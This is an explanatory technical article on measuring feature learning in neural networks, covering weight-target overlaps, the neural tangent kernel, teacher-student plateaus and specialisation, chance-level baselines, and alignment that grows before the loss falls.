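# How feature learning in neural networks is measured, and what the measures show about generalisation

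## What counts as a feature, and tasks whose correct features are known

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which is the mismatch between the function's outputs and a set of examples. During training, the units inside a network often become selective, responding strongly to some patterns in the input and hardly at all to others. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the statistical theory of networks, calls this selectivity feature learning when the patterns help relate inputs to the desired outputs. Many researchers credit feature learning for networks' good performance on data outside the training set. To test that idea, they need ways to detect feature learning, and the loss alone is a poor indicator of it.

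A falling training loss shows that a network fits its data, but not which properties of the input it uses to do so. Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1. The correct label is x₁, but the two coordinates are equal in every training example. A network that outputs x₂ then has zero training loss, but it is right only half the time on new inputs whose coordinates are independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies a less extreme version, in which a misleading cue agrees with the label in most training examples and contradicts it in the rest. Its analysis of a simple case implies that networks learn the cue first, because the examples where the cue matches the label dominate the data.

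A network can also make progress that its loss curves don't show. In grokking, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) counts grokking among the phenomena that make training loss and accuracy less reliable as signals of generalisation.

### A two-layer network and its training

Much of the exact theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. An input x is a list of d numbers. Hidden unit j has a weight vector wⱼ, also of d numbers, and an offset bⱼ. Its activation is

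hⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where σ is a fixed function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the activations:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ(x).

The vectors wⱼ form the rows of the first-layer weight matrix W, and the numbers aⱼ form the readout. Deeper networks have more layers between input and readout, but the last step is usually still linear.

Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to all the parameters θ, then moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero.

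*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the empirical loss as the mean error over the training examples and the population loss as the expected error over the whole input distribution. The population loss is the generalisation error, which researchers estimate in practice from a finite test set. For the network that outputs x₂ when the label is x₁, with squared error, the training loss is 0 and the generalisation error is 2, because the squared difference is 4 on half of all new inputs and 0 on the rest.

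### Three things called a feature

A feature is roughly a property of the input that a network computes internally, but the term has been hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a satisfactory definition "quite challenging" to create and offered three working ones instead. Researchers identify features from weights, activations or a kernel.

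A hidden unit with weight vector wⱼ responds to an input x only through wⱼ · x, so the direction of wⱼ determines which property of the input the unit detects. If theory gives a correct direction u, a researcher can compare wⱼ with u by computing their overlap, which is the inner product wⱼ · u, or their cosine similarity, which divides the overlap by the lengths of both vectors and so runs from −1 to 1. With wⱼ = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the overlap is 3 and the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling the weights doubles the overlap but does not change the cosine similarity.

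**Activation directions.** Interpretability researchers study hidden activations instead. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) treats a layer's activation vector as a sum, h(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ. The feature vector φᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, and fᵢ(x), which may be a complicated nonlinear function of x, measures how strongly pattern i is present in the input. A layer can hold more feature directions than it has units if the directions are only nearly perpendicular, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A single unit then need not correspond to a single feature.

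**Kernel eigenfunctions.** A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs, for instance by the inner product h(x) · h(x′) of their hidden activations. A function e is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ, if averaging K(x, x′)e(x′) over x′ gives λe(x). When gradient descent fits a function with a fixed kernel, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), where t is training time, so larger eigenvalues mean faster learning (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*). For example, suppose the kernel is x · x′ and each input has two uncorrelated components with mean zero, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 1. The eigenfunctions are proportional to x₁ and x₂, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, whatever the labels are, so gradient descent with this kernel is slow to fit a label that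 depends on x₂.

These readings can conflict for the same network. Suppose two linear hidden units, with σ(z) = z, have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees and adjusting the readout to compensate leaves the function f and the kernel h(x) · h(x′) unchanged, but lowers the cosine similarity between the first unit's weight vector and the direction (1, 0) from 1 to 0.71. A nonlinear σ removes most of this freedom to rotate the weights without changing f.

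In other cases, the measures change together. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) proved that one large gradient step in a high-dimensional two-layer network changes the kernel in a task-dependent way, raising the eigenvalues aligned with the target direction. The change in the weights therefore also shows up in the eigenfunctions and their learning speeds.

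### The neural tangent kernel, lazy training and rich training

One kernel describes training itself. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), with gradients taken over θ.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how far a small gradient step on the example x′ moves the output at x. Jacot and Gabriel (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the NTK of an ordinary network is random at the start and varies during training, but stays constant in the limit of infinite width. This limit requires a particular scaling. In an example in the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), n hidden units have weights of unit variance and the output is multiplied by 1/√n.

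Training is lazy when the NTK stays almost fixed, and rich when the internal features change substantially. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term "lazy" for a model that behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. The paper's example of a two-layer ReLU network with large initial weights shows that width is not the only cause of lazy training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe both extremes for two-layer networks. A very large initialisation scale gives kernel behaviour, while a very small one gives long plateaus in the loss separated by sharp drops, each of which occurs when the network learns a feature.

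For a network with a single linear hidden unit, f(x) = a(w · x), a formula in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) gives the NTK as xᵀMx′, where M = wwᵀ + a²I and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of M are the weights that the kernel gives to the inputs x₁ and x₂. Suppose the label is x₁, the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and unit variance, and the network is trained by gradient flow on the population loss until it converges.

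| Training | Starting weights | Final weights | Kernel weight on x₁ | Kernel weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | a = 0.1, w = (0.1, 0.1) | a ≈ 1, w ≈ (1, 0) | 0.02 → 2.00 | 0.02 → 1.00 |
| Lazy | a = 10, w = (0, 0) | a ≈ 10, w ≈ (0.1, 0) | 100 → 100.02 | 100 → 100.01 |

In the rich run, the kernel weights the two inputs equally at the start and weights x₁ twice as heavily as x₂ at the end. In the lazy run, it barely changes. Both networks learn f(x) = x₁ with zero generalisation error, and in both the final w points exactly along x₁, because a single linear unit cannot compute the label any other way. A score based on kernel change therefore differs between the two runs even though they generalise equally well, whereas a score based on the final weight direction is the same for both.

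The difference matters when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task. Under lazy training, the kernel's eigenvalues determine from the start which functions the network learns quickly, as *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes, and the labels cannot change those eigenvalues.

### Four tasks with known features

The correct features for photographs and text are not known in advance, so researchers build tasks whose solutions they know. Four such tasks recur throughout the literature. In each, a target direction is a vector that the known solution depends on.

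**Learning from a teacher network.** One network with fixed random weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version in which the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and the teacher has M hidden units. The target directions are the teacher's M first-layer weight vectors. The student's units have no fixed correspondence to the teacher's, so the two networks are compared using a table of overlaps between every student unit and every teacher unit. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the starting weights strongly influence whether student units come to match individual teacher units.

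Goldt and colleagues define the generalisation error as half the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. They compute it from the overlaps within and between the two networks, together with both readouts. Cosine similarity alone does not determine this error, because the error also depends on the length of the student's weight vector. If the teacher outputs u · x, where u has length 1, and the student outputs w · x, the error is ½|w − u|². At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a student of length 1 has an error of 0.2, while a student of length 3 has an error of 2.6, which is worse than the 0.5 from always outputting zero.

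A **multi-index function** has the form f(x) = g(Ux), where U has r rows and r is much smaller than the input dimension d, so the label depends on the input only through a few directions. If r = 1, it is called a single-index function. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, call g the link function and the space spanned by the rows of U the index space. For example, Göring and colleagues drew three random perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions and used a random degree-five polynomial as g.

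The rows of U are the target directions, but the target function determines only their span, the index space. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are the projections of x on two rows, then z₁z₂ = ½(s² − t²), where s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The two pairs of directions are 45 degrees apart and describe the same function equally well, so a fair measure compares the learned weights with the whole index space.

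In the **sparse parity** task, each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner is not given the positions of those k values. In the experiments of Chou and colleagues, n is 40 and k is 3, so there are 9,880 possible subsets. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses as its target direction the vector u with a 1 at each relevant coordinate and 0 elsewhere. This direction is enough to compute the label, because the number of relevant coordinates equal to −1 is (k − u · x)/2, and the label is +1 when that number is even. For example, if the relevant values are +1, −1 and −1, then u · x = −1, the count is 2 and the label is +1. Flipping the sign of a nonzero entry of u gives a direction that works just as well, so the task determines which coordinates matter but not the signs of their entries in u.

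Parity is hard to learn because the product over any wrong subset of coordinates has zero correlation with the label, even when the subset contains two of the three correct coordinates. Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent nonetheless makes steady progress that is not visible in the loss.

**Addition modulo p.** The input is a pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, and the label is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 5, the pair 3 and 4 gives 2. A common encoding uses p inputs for a and p for b, setting the input that matches each number to 1 and the rest to 0. Each unit therefore has one weight for every possible value of a and one for every possible value of b. In the target directions, these weights form waves. The weight for a is cos(2πka/p) or sin(2πka/p), for some whole-number frequency k, and the weights for b have the same form. These waves represent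 each number as an angle, and angles wrap round at 360 degrees just as sums modulo p wrap round at p. With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 and 4 become 216 and 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same angle as 144 degrees and so represents 2.

For prime p, any frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 works, and different networks may learn different ones. A lookup table of all p² sums would also be correct, but it would contain no waves. The waves are therefore the features of one known solution. Kunin and colleagues show that a certain class of two-layer networks learns this solution one frequency at a time.

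This task is also the standard example of grokking. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs. A network trained on some of them can reach full accuracy on those pairs long before its accuracy on the rest rises much above chance (1/113, or 0.9 per cent).

### Three questions for every measure

As Bruna and Hsu note, a random direction in d dimensions has, by chance, a cosine similarity of about 1/√d in size with any fixed target. That is 0.16 in 40 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Picking the best of many units raises this baseline. Among 1,000 random vectors in 40 dimensions, the best-aligned one typically reaches about 0.5 in absolute value. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "feature learning" to mean weak recovery of the index space. This requires the overlap to exceed chance by a margin that doesn't vanish as d grows, but the overlap can still be well below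 1.

A measure of feature learning may reflect how a network fits its training sample or what it learns about the true task. Networks can fit randomly shuffled labels, and their weights and kernels change as they do so, although there is no true rule to find. Göring and colleagues test measures by training the same architecture once on true labels and once on shuffled ones, then comparing the scores. If a measure gives similar scores in both cases, it tracks only how the network fits a sample.

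A network can align closely with the correct features and still fail on new data. For sparse parity with k = 3, take a hidden layer whose units all weight the same two of the three relevant coordinates equally and ignore everything else. Each unit has a cosine similarity of 2/√6, or 0.82, with the target direction, five times the chance level in 40 dimensions. Yet no readout can use these units to predict the label better than a coin toss. Multi-index functions allow a subtler failure. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, training the first layer for too long turns every weight vector towards the most dominant directions of the index space. Each unit then aligns well with a correct direction, but the layer no longer represents the weaker directions, so the network cannot learn the function.

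## Overlap between weight vectors and the target directions

When a task's target directions are known, the most direct test of feature learning is to compare the learned weights with them. In the teacher-student setting, the full set of overlaps also determines the generalisation error exactly, so researchers can work out how much a given alignment score implies about performance and what else they need to know to predict it.

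### Order parameters and the error they determine

Suppose the student has K hidden units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_K, and the teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors u₁, …, u_M. Three tables of inner products describe the pair:

- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · uₙ compares student unit i with teacher unit n.
- Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ compares student units with each other. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the student vectors.
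- Tₙₘ = uₙ · uₘ compares teacher units with each other.

Physicists call these numbers order parameters because a few of them summarise a system with many components. Some papers, including Goldt and colleagues' paper, divide each inner product by the input dimension because they use individual weights of order 1. The task fixes T, while R and Q change during training. Interpreting R requires knowing T, because if two teacher vectors overlap by 0.5, a student unit that copies the first also overlaps with the second by 0.5.

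The outputs of the two networks depend on an input x only through the projections λᵢ = wᵢ · x and ρₙ = uₙ · x. If the components of x are independent standard normal numbers, these K + M projections are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances completely determine their distribution. Because the components of x are uncorrelated and have variance 1, ⟨λᵢρₙ⟩ = wᵢ · uₙ = Rᵢₙ, where ⟨·⟩ is the average over inputs. Similarly, ⟨λᵢλₖ⟩ = Qᵢₖ and ⟨ρₙρₘ⟩ = Tₙₘ. Once the readouts are known, R, Q and T therefore determine the average squared difference between the two outputs, whatever the input dimension.

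In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used this reduction to solve the training of two-layer networks with any number of hidden units, building on earlier work by Biehl and Schwarze. Their hidden units apply the S-shaped function g(z) = erf(z/√2), which runs from −1 to 1. It is convenient because the average of a product has a closed form. For two mean-zero Gaussian variables with variances A and B and covariance C,

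⟨g(a)g(b)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin(C/√((1+A)(1+B))).

For one student unit and one teacher unit, both with readout 1, expanding the half squared error ½⟨(g(λ) − g(ρ))²⟩ gives three such averages:

error = (1/π)[arcsin(Q/(1+Q)) + arcsin(T/(1+T)) − 2 arcsin(R/√((1+Q)(1+T)))].

With more units, the error has one arcsine term for every pair of units. The table below evaluates the one-unit formula for a teacher vector of length 1, so T = 1.

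| Student length | Q | R | Cosine similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output always zero) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a cosine similarity of 0.5, a student of length 1 has a slightly higher error than a network that always outputs zero. Shortening its weight vector to length 0.4 leaves the cosine unchanged and brings the error well below that of the zero output. The student in the second-last row has exactly the right direction but the wrong length, and its error equals that of a unit-length student with a cosine of about 0.93. The cosine therefore sets the lowest error the student can reach, and how close it gets to that minimum depends on its length.

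The calculation assumes that every input direction has the same variance. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the relevant overlap is wᵢ · Σuₙ. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have variances 9 and 1, a teacher vector (1, 0) and a student vector (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but their projections have a correlation of 0.95. The cosine understates how well the student predicts the teacher because the student's error lies along the input that varies less.

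Real inputs are not Gaussian, but in high dimensions this often matters little, because each projection adds up many small terms and so is close to Gaussian. Goldt and colleagues checked this by replacing the random inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits while still using a teacher network to generate the labels. The final errors agreed well with those for Gaussian inputs.

### The plateau and specialisation

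During training, the order parameters R and Q follow a closed set of differential equations in the limit of large input dimension, if each example appears only once. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, note that these equations are easy to solve numerically even for large K and M. Goldt and colleagues later proved that, for smooth bounded activation functions, the overlaps in an actual training run differ from the solution by an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the input dimension.

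Saad and Solla applied the equations to a student and a teacher with three hidden units each. The teacher vectors were perpendicular and of length 1, and every readout was fixed at 1, an arrangement known as a soft committee machine. The error first fell quickly and then stopped falling for a long time. On this plateau, every student unit overlapped equally with every teacher unit. For a small learning rate and K units in each network, the plateau values are

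R = 1/√(K(2K−1)) and Qᵢₖ = 1/(2K−1) for every pair of student units, including each unit with itself.

For K = 3, R is about 0.258 and every entry of Q is 0.2. Because the overlap between two student vectors equals their squared length, the vectors are identical. All three point along the sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃, so the student's three units represent only one feature. Its error is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero. A single shared direction therefore removes 96 per cent of the error, and learning the three features separately removes the rest.

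The plateau is unstable. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, training enlarges the difference until each student unit matches a different teacher unit, a process called specialisation. Let R now stand for a student unit's overlap with its matched teacher unit and S for its overlap with each of the others. Saad and Solla showed that growth in R − S does not change the error to first order. R − S therefore starts to rise while the loss is still flat. Linear networks show a similar delay between alignment and the fall in loss.

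| Three-unit student | Cosine with matched teacher unit | Cosine with each other teacher unit | Mean cosine over all nine pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the plateau | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.0203 |
| After specialisation | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The mean cosine over all pairs falls as the network improves, and the mean squared cosine is 1/3 in both states. Only a measure that separates the matched pairs from the others, such as R − S, shows the improvement.

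The length of the plateau depends on how unequal the overlaps are at the start. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds a similar plateau in convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the input. In these networks the asymmetry grows exponentially from an initial size of about 1/√D, where D is the input dimension, so the time to leave the plateau grows only as log D. A flat stretch in the overlaps can therefore mean that a small difference has not yet grown large enough to see, and stopping the run then would be misleading about what the network can learn.

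With a fixed training set, specialisation also depends on the number of examples. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr analysed very noisy training on such a set and defined specialisation as R > S. With two hidden units, R − S rises continuously from zero once the training set passes a critical size, but with three or more it jumps. The transitions differ because exchanging R and S gives an equivalent state only when there are two units.

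Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, found a jump for very wide networks too. In their analysis, the unspecialised state remained locally stable even when the training set was many times larger than the number of weights, so a network can stay in that state although a much better solution exists. Their simulations with 10 hidden units, 150 inputs and five examples per weight ended up on both specialised and unspecialised plateaus. For ReLU units, *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) reports a gradual transition in the limit of many hidden units. The architecture therefore partly determines whether an overlap score jumps or rises smoothly as the data grow, and a jump alone is not evidence of a better solution.

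### Students larger than their teacher

A student with more units than its teacher (K > M) cannot match it one to one. Goldt and colleagues studied what the K − M surplus units do when the teacher's labels contain random noise of variance σ². They began by training only the first layer, with all readout weights fixed at 1.

With sigmoidal (erf) units, M of the student units each specialised to one teacher unit. The surplus units had nothing to match and picked up noise from the labels. For a small learning rate η, the final error was approximately

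(σ²η/2π)(K − M + M/√3).

With a two-unit teacher, increasing the student from two units to five multiplies this error by 3.6. At the noise level used in the experiments (σ = 0.01, with η = 0.05), the error is still tiny, rising from about 0.9 to 3.3 millionths. Without label noise, it tends to zero for any K ≥ M.

ReLU students ended differently, with every student unit overlapping some teacher unit and no one-to-one matching. A sum of ReLU units is easy to rewrite with a different number of units. For example, one unit with weight vector u computes the same function as two units with weight vector u/2 each. The error under label noise still grew in proportion to σ²η(K − M). Clean specialisation therefore did not distinguish good students from bad ones in this experiment. The extra error came from spare adjustable weights, which both kinds of network had.

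Training the readouts as well changed the result for sigmoidal networks. In a run with five student units (K = 5) and two teacher units (M = 2), two student units matched the first teacher unit, with overlaps of about 0.85, and the other three matched the second. The readouts within each group added up to roughly that teacher unit's readout, so the student averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. The student's error fell as K grew, whereas in ReLU networks the error stayed constant with K.

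Even the scale of the output can determine which pattern appears. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, fixed the readouts of a sigmoidal student at values proportional to 1/K. Every student unit then came to match a teacher unit, and the error under label noise fell as K increased, as it had when Goldt and colleagues trained both layers. The plateau also lengthened in proportion to K. Counting the units that match a target direction is therefore informative only together with the readouts, because an unmatched unit adds error in one sigmoidal student, while in another every unit has a match and the duplicates reduce the error.

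### Matching units and comparing subspaces

Summarising the table R in one score requires a way to pair student units with teacher units. The simplest way is to score each student unit by its highest cosine with any teacher unit, but this can hide a missing feature. Suppose the first of two student units has cosines 0.8 and 0.6 with the two teacher vectors, and the second has cosines 0.9 and 0.1. Both match the first teacher unit best, so the average score is 0.85. If each teacher unit can be used only once, the best assignment pairs the first student unit with the second teacher unit, and the average falls to (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75.

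Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, use such a one-to-one assignment, choosing the permutation with the largest total. They compute one version by adding the overlaps, so a reversed vector counts as wrong, and another by adding the squared overlaps, which ignores the sign.

Whether to keep the sign of the overlap depends on the network. Reversing the weight vector of an erf unit reverses its output. If the readout is free to change sign, it can cancel that reversal, so the sign of the overlap carries no information. The sign matters when the readout is fixed at 1. In the one-unit example with Q = T = 1, a student with R = −1 has an error of 0.667, twice the error at R = 0, yet it would get a perfect score if the sign were ignored.

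An average over matched units can also hide differences between them. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the theory to a network with three layers of weights, where the overlap in the first layer varies with the size of the readouts that follow. In the second layer, how well the weights are learned varies across both rows and columns, so describing the overlap requires a table.

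For multi-index functions, the target is the whole index space and not a set of individual vectors. Principal angles compare two spaces without depending on the choice of vectors within them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the learned space and make them the columns of a matrix A.
2. Do the same for the target space, giving a matrix B.
3. Compute the singular values of AᵀB, which are the amounts by which this matrix stretches its principal directions. They lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles.

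Suppose the target space in three dimensions is spanned by the first two coordinate axes, while the learned space is spanned by the first axis and the diagonal between the second and third axes. The cosines are 1 and 0.71, so the angles are 0 and 45 degrees. The learned space fully captures the first target direction but only partly captures the second. The smallest cosine is the strictest score because it measures how well the learned space captures the worst-covered target direction.

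On the plateau, all of the three-unit student's vectors point along u₁ + u₂ + u₃, so the learned space contains that direction but neither of the other two orthogonal directions in the teacher's space. This test therefore gives cosines of 1, 0 and 0, although each student vector has a cosine of 0.58 with every teacher vector.

### How much alignment arises by chance

The chance level of about 1/√d follows from symmetry. If v is a uniformly random unit vector in d dimensions and the first axis points along the target, their cosine similarity is v₁, the first component of v. The squares of the d components add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of v₁² is 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

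A similar calculation gives the higher baseline for the best-aligned of many units. For large d, the cosine is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. Among 1,000 random units, the largest cosine should be near the value that a single unit exceeds with probability 1/1,000. In 100 dimensions, that value is about 0.33 (3.3 standard deviations) if overlaps of either sign count, and about 0.31 if only positive overlaps count.

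Zhou and colleagues count an overlap as a sign of specialisation only if it exceeds the largest value expected among k random overlaps, which grows as √(2 log k) standard deviations. For k = 1,000 in 100 dimensions, this formula gives a threshold of 0.37. The formula is exact only for very large k, and here it sets the threshold too high, which makes the test stricter.

The baseline rises further with the number of targets. With ten perpendicular target directions and 1,000 random units in 100 dimensions, the highest cosine among the 10,000 pairs is typically about 0.39. The baseline falls as the dimension grows. In 10,000 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random units has a cosine of only 0.034 with a single target. A score of 0.33 is therefore unremarkable in 100 dimensions but about ten times the chance level in 10,000.

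Subspace scores have their own baseline, because a random p-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space contains, on average, p/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. If a layer has 50 random units in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a target direction and the space they span is about √0.5, or 0.71. With 100 units, the span is the whole input space, so every target has a cosine of 1 with it before training. Measuring a wide layer therefore takes a further step to pick out the few directions the network relies on. One option is the average gradient outer product, a matrix that shows which input directions change the output most.

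These formulas describe only random directions. Training can turn weights towards input directions with high variance even if the labels are meaningless, which raises the scores if the targets lie along those directions. A safer baseline comes from applying the same matching and choice of best unit to the network's initial weights and to a copy trained on shuffled labels.

### Good predictions with chance-level overlaps

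A low overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned little. The classic results on specialisation concern narrow networks. Zhou and colleagues let the number of hidden units grow in proportion to the input dimension, and found that the student then does much of its learning before any of its units resembles a teacher unit.

They expand the activation function in polynomials of increasing degree. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function, then the quadratic part. The test loss falls in both stages, while the overlaps between individual student and teacher units remain at about 1/√d, no larger than chance. Individual student units align with individual teacher units only after these stages, which lowers the loss further.

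The reason is that many different sets of weight vectors give the same quadratic function. For example,

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²,

so two squaring units along the coordinate axes compute the same output as two units along the diagonals. With many units, a rotation of this kind can spread each teacher vector thinly over all the student vectors. The matrix WᵀW, which records how strongly the layer amplifies each input direction, is nevertheless the same for student and teacher. In one of the experiments, with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs, the activation function had no terms beyond the quadratic. The test loss fell to zero, and the theory that describes its whole course assumes that no student unit specialises.

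The 400 random teacher vectors span all 100 input dimensions, so comparing subspaces would not help here. Comparing WᵀW with the teacher's corresponding matrix would detect the learning.

For other activation functions, the time to specialisation depends on r, the lowest degree above two that appears in the expansion. At a fixed learning rate, this time grows as k^(1+r/2), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of hidden units. With r = 3, doubling both the width and the input dimension multiplies the time by nearly six. Simulations with up to 560 hidden units followed the prediction. A training run on a wide network may therefore end with useful learning but no specialised units simply because it was too short.

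### Recovering the directions of a multi-index function

Recent theoretical work on multi-index functions concerns how many examples a learner needs to find the target directions. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) describes weak recovery of the index space (better-than-chance overlap with it) as a natural first stage of feature learning. Different directions can pass this stage at different times. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) defines each direction's threshold as the smallest number of examples at which an estimate correlates with that direction better than chance. It matches estimates to directions by the best permutation.

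*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* divides the index space into an easy part and a hard part. Suppose the label depends on two projections, z₁ and z₂, and swapping them doesn't change it. The sum z₁ + z₂ is then generally easy to detect, because its average differs between labels. The difference z₁ − z₂ is hard to detect, because positive and negative differences are equally likely for any label and any value of the sum, so its average is zero.

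A two-unit committee teacher has one direction that is easy to learn and one that is harder, which explains why training plateaus. All the student units first align with the easy direction, the sum of the two teacher vectors. To specialise, they must also learn the harder direction, the difference between the two vectors.

The paper proves that, in the limit of large dimension, the weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of gradient steps. For the easy directions, it cites an earlier proof that, under suitable conditions, the smallest singular value of their overlap matrix with the weights stays above a positive constant. Learning the hard directions takes longer and requires enough data. Above a certain ratio of examples to input dimensions, the loss surface develops a downward-curving direction that points partly towards the hard part of the index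 space. Simulations support the idea that later training follows this direction, but there is no proof yet.

In the simplest example, the label is z², where z is the projection on one target direction, and the student is a single unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The experiments used up to 4,000 input dimensions and counted a run as successful if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. The predicted threshold from random starting weights was about 6 examples per dimension, and the observed success rates matched it well. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, so a student can fail to align because of the training method even when the data contain enough information to find the direction.

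A longer run, with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, showed grokking. The training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the cosine stayed low. Later the cosine rose to nearly 1 as the gap between test and training loss closed, which is how a measure of feature learning should behave. Both losses levelled off at around 0.6 instead of zero, because a single GeLU unit cannot compute z² even when its weight vector points in exactly the right direction.

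## Alignment that grows before the loss falls

During the training plateau of a soft committee machine, differences between the student units' overlaps start to grow before the error falls. The same order appears in two other settings. In two-layer linear networks with small initial weights, the weights turn towards the right directions while they are still too small to affect the output. In networks that learn sparse parity, the weights on the relevant inputs grow steadily, but accuracy stays near chance until their effect stands out from the combined effect of all the other weights.

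### Small weights turn before they grow

Consider again a single linear hidden unit, f(x) = a(w · x), with uncorrelated inputs of mean zero and unit variance. The label is now u · x, where u has length 1. Let w∥ be the component of w along u, and w⊥ the rest of w. While all the weights are small, gradient flow on half the squared error reduces to

da/dt ≈ w∥, dw∥/dt ≈ a, dw⊥/dt ≈ 0.

The readout a and the component w∥ drive each other's growth, so both grow roughly as eᵗ while w⊥ hardly moves. As a result, w turns towards u. The loss falls later because it depends on the product a·w∥, which has to reach 1 and starts out far smaller than either factor. The table follows a unit that starts with a = w∥ = 0.001 and a perpendicular part of length 0.01. Its initial cosine of 0.10 is the chance level in 100 dimensions.

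| Time | Cosine with target | a·w∥ | Loss as a share of its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.00005 | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 95.7% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 20.6% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.02% |

Starting with weights ten times smaller would leave the cosines unchanged and delay the fall in loss by log 10, or about 2.3, time units.

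Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this order of events silent alignment. They analysed wider two-layer linear networks with the label s(u · x), where s is the target's strength. Alignment takes a time of about 1/s, however small the initial weights are. The loss starts to fall at a time proportional to log(s/ε²)/s, where ε is the scale of the initial weights, so smaller initial weights leave a longer gap between alignment and the fall in loss.

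Their measure of alignment comes from the NTK. If K is the matrix of NTK values between all pairs of training inputs and y is the list of labels, the kernel–target alignment is

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when K is proportional to yyᵀ. With labels of ±1, this means that the kernel treats two inputs as similar exactly when their labels agree. Dividing by ‖K‖ removes the kernel's overall size, so the score can rise while the kernel is still tiny.

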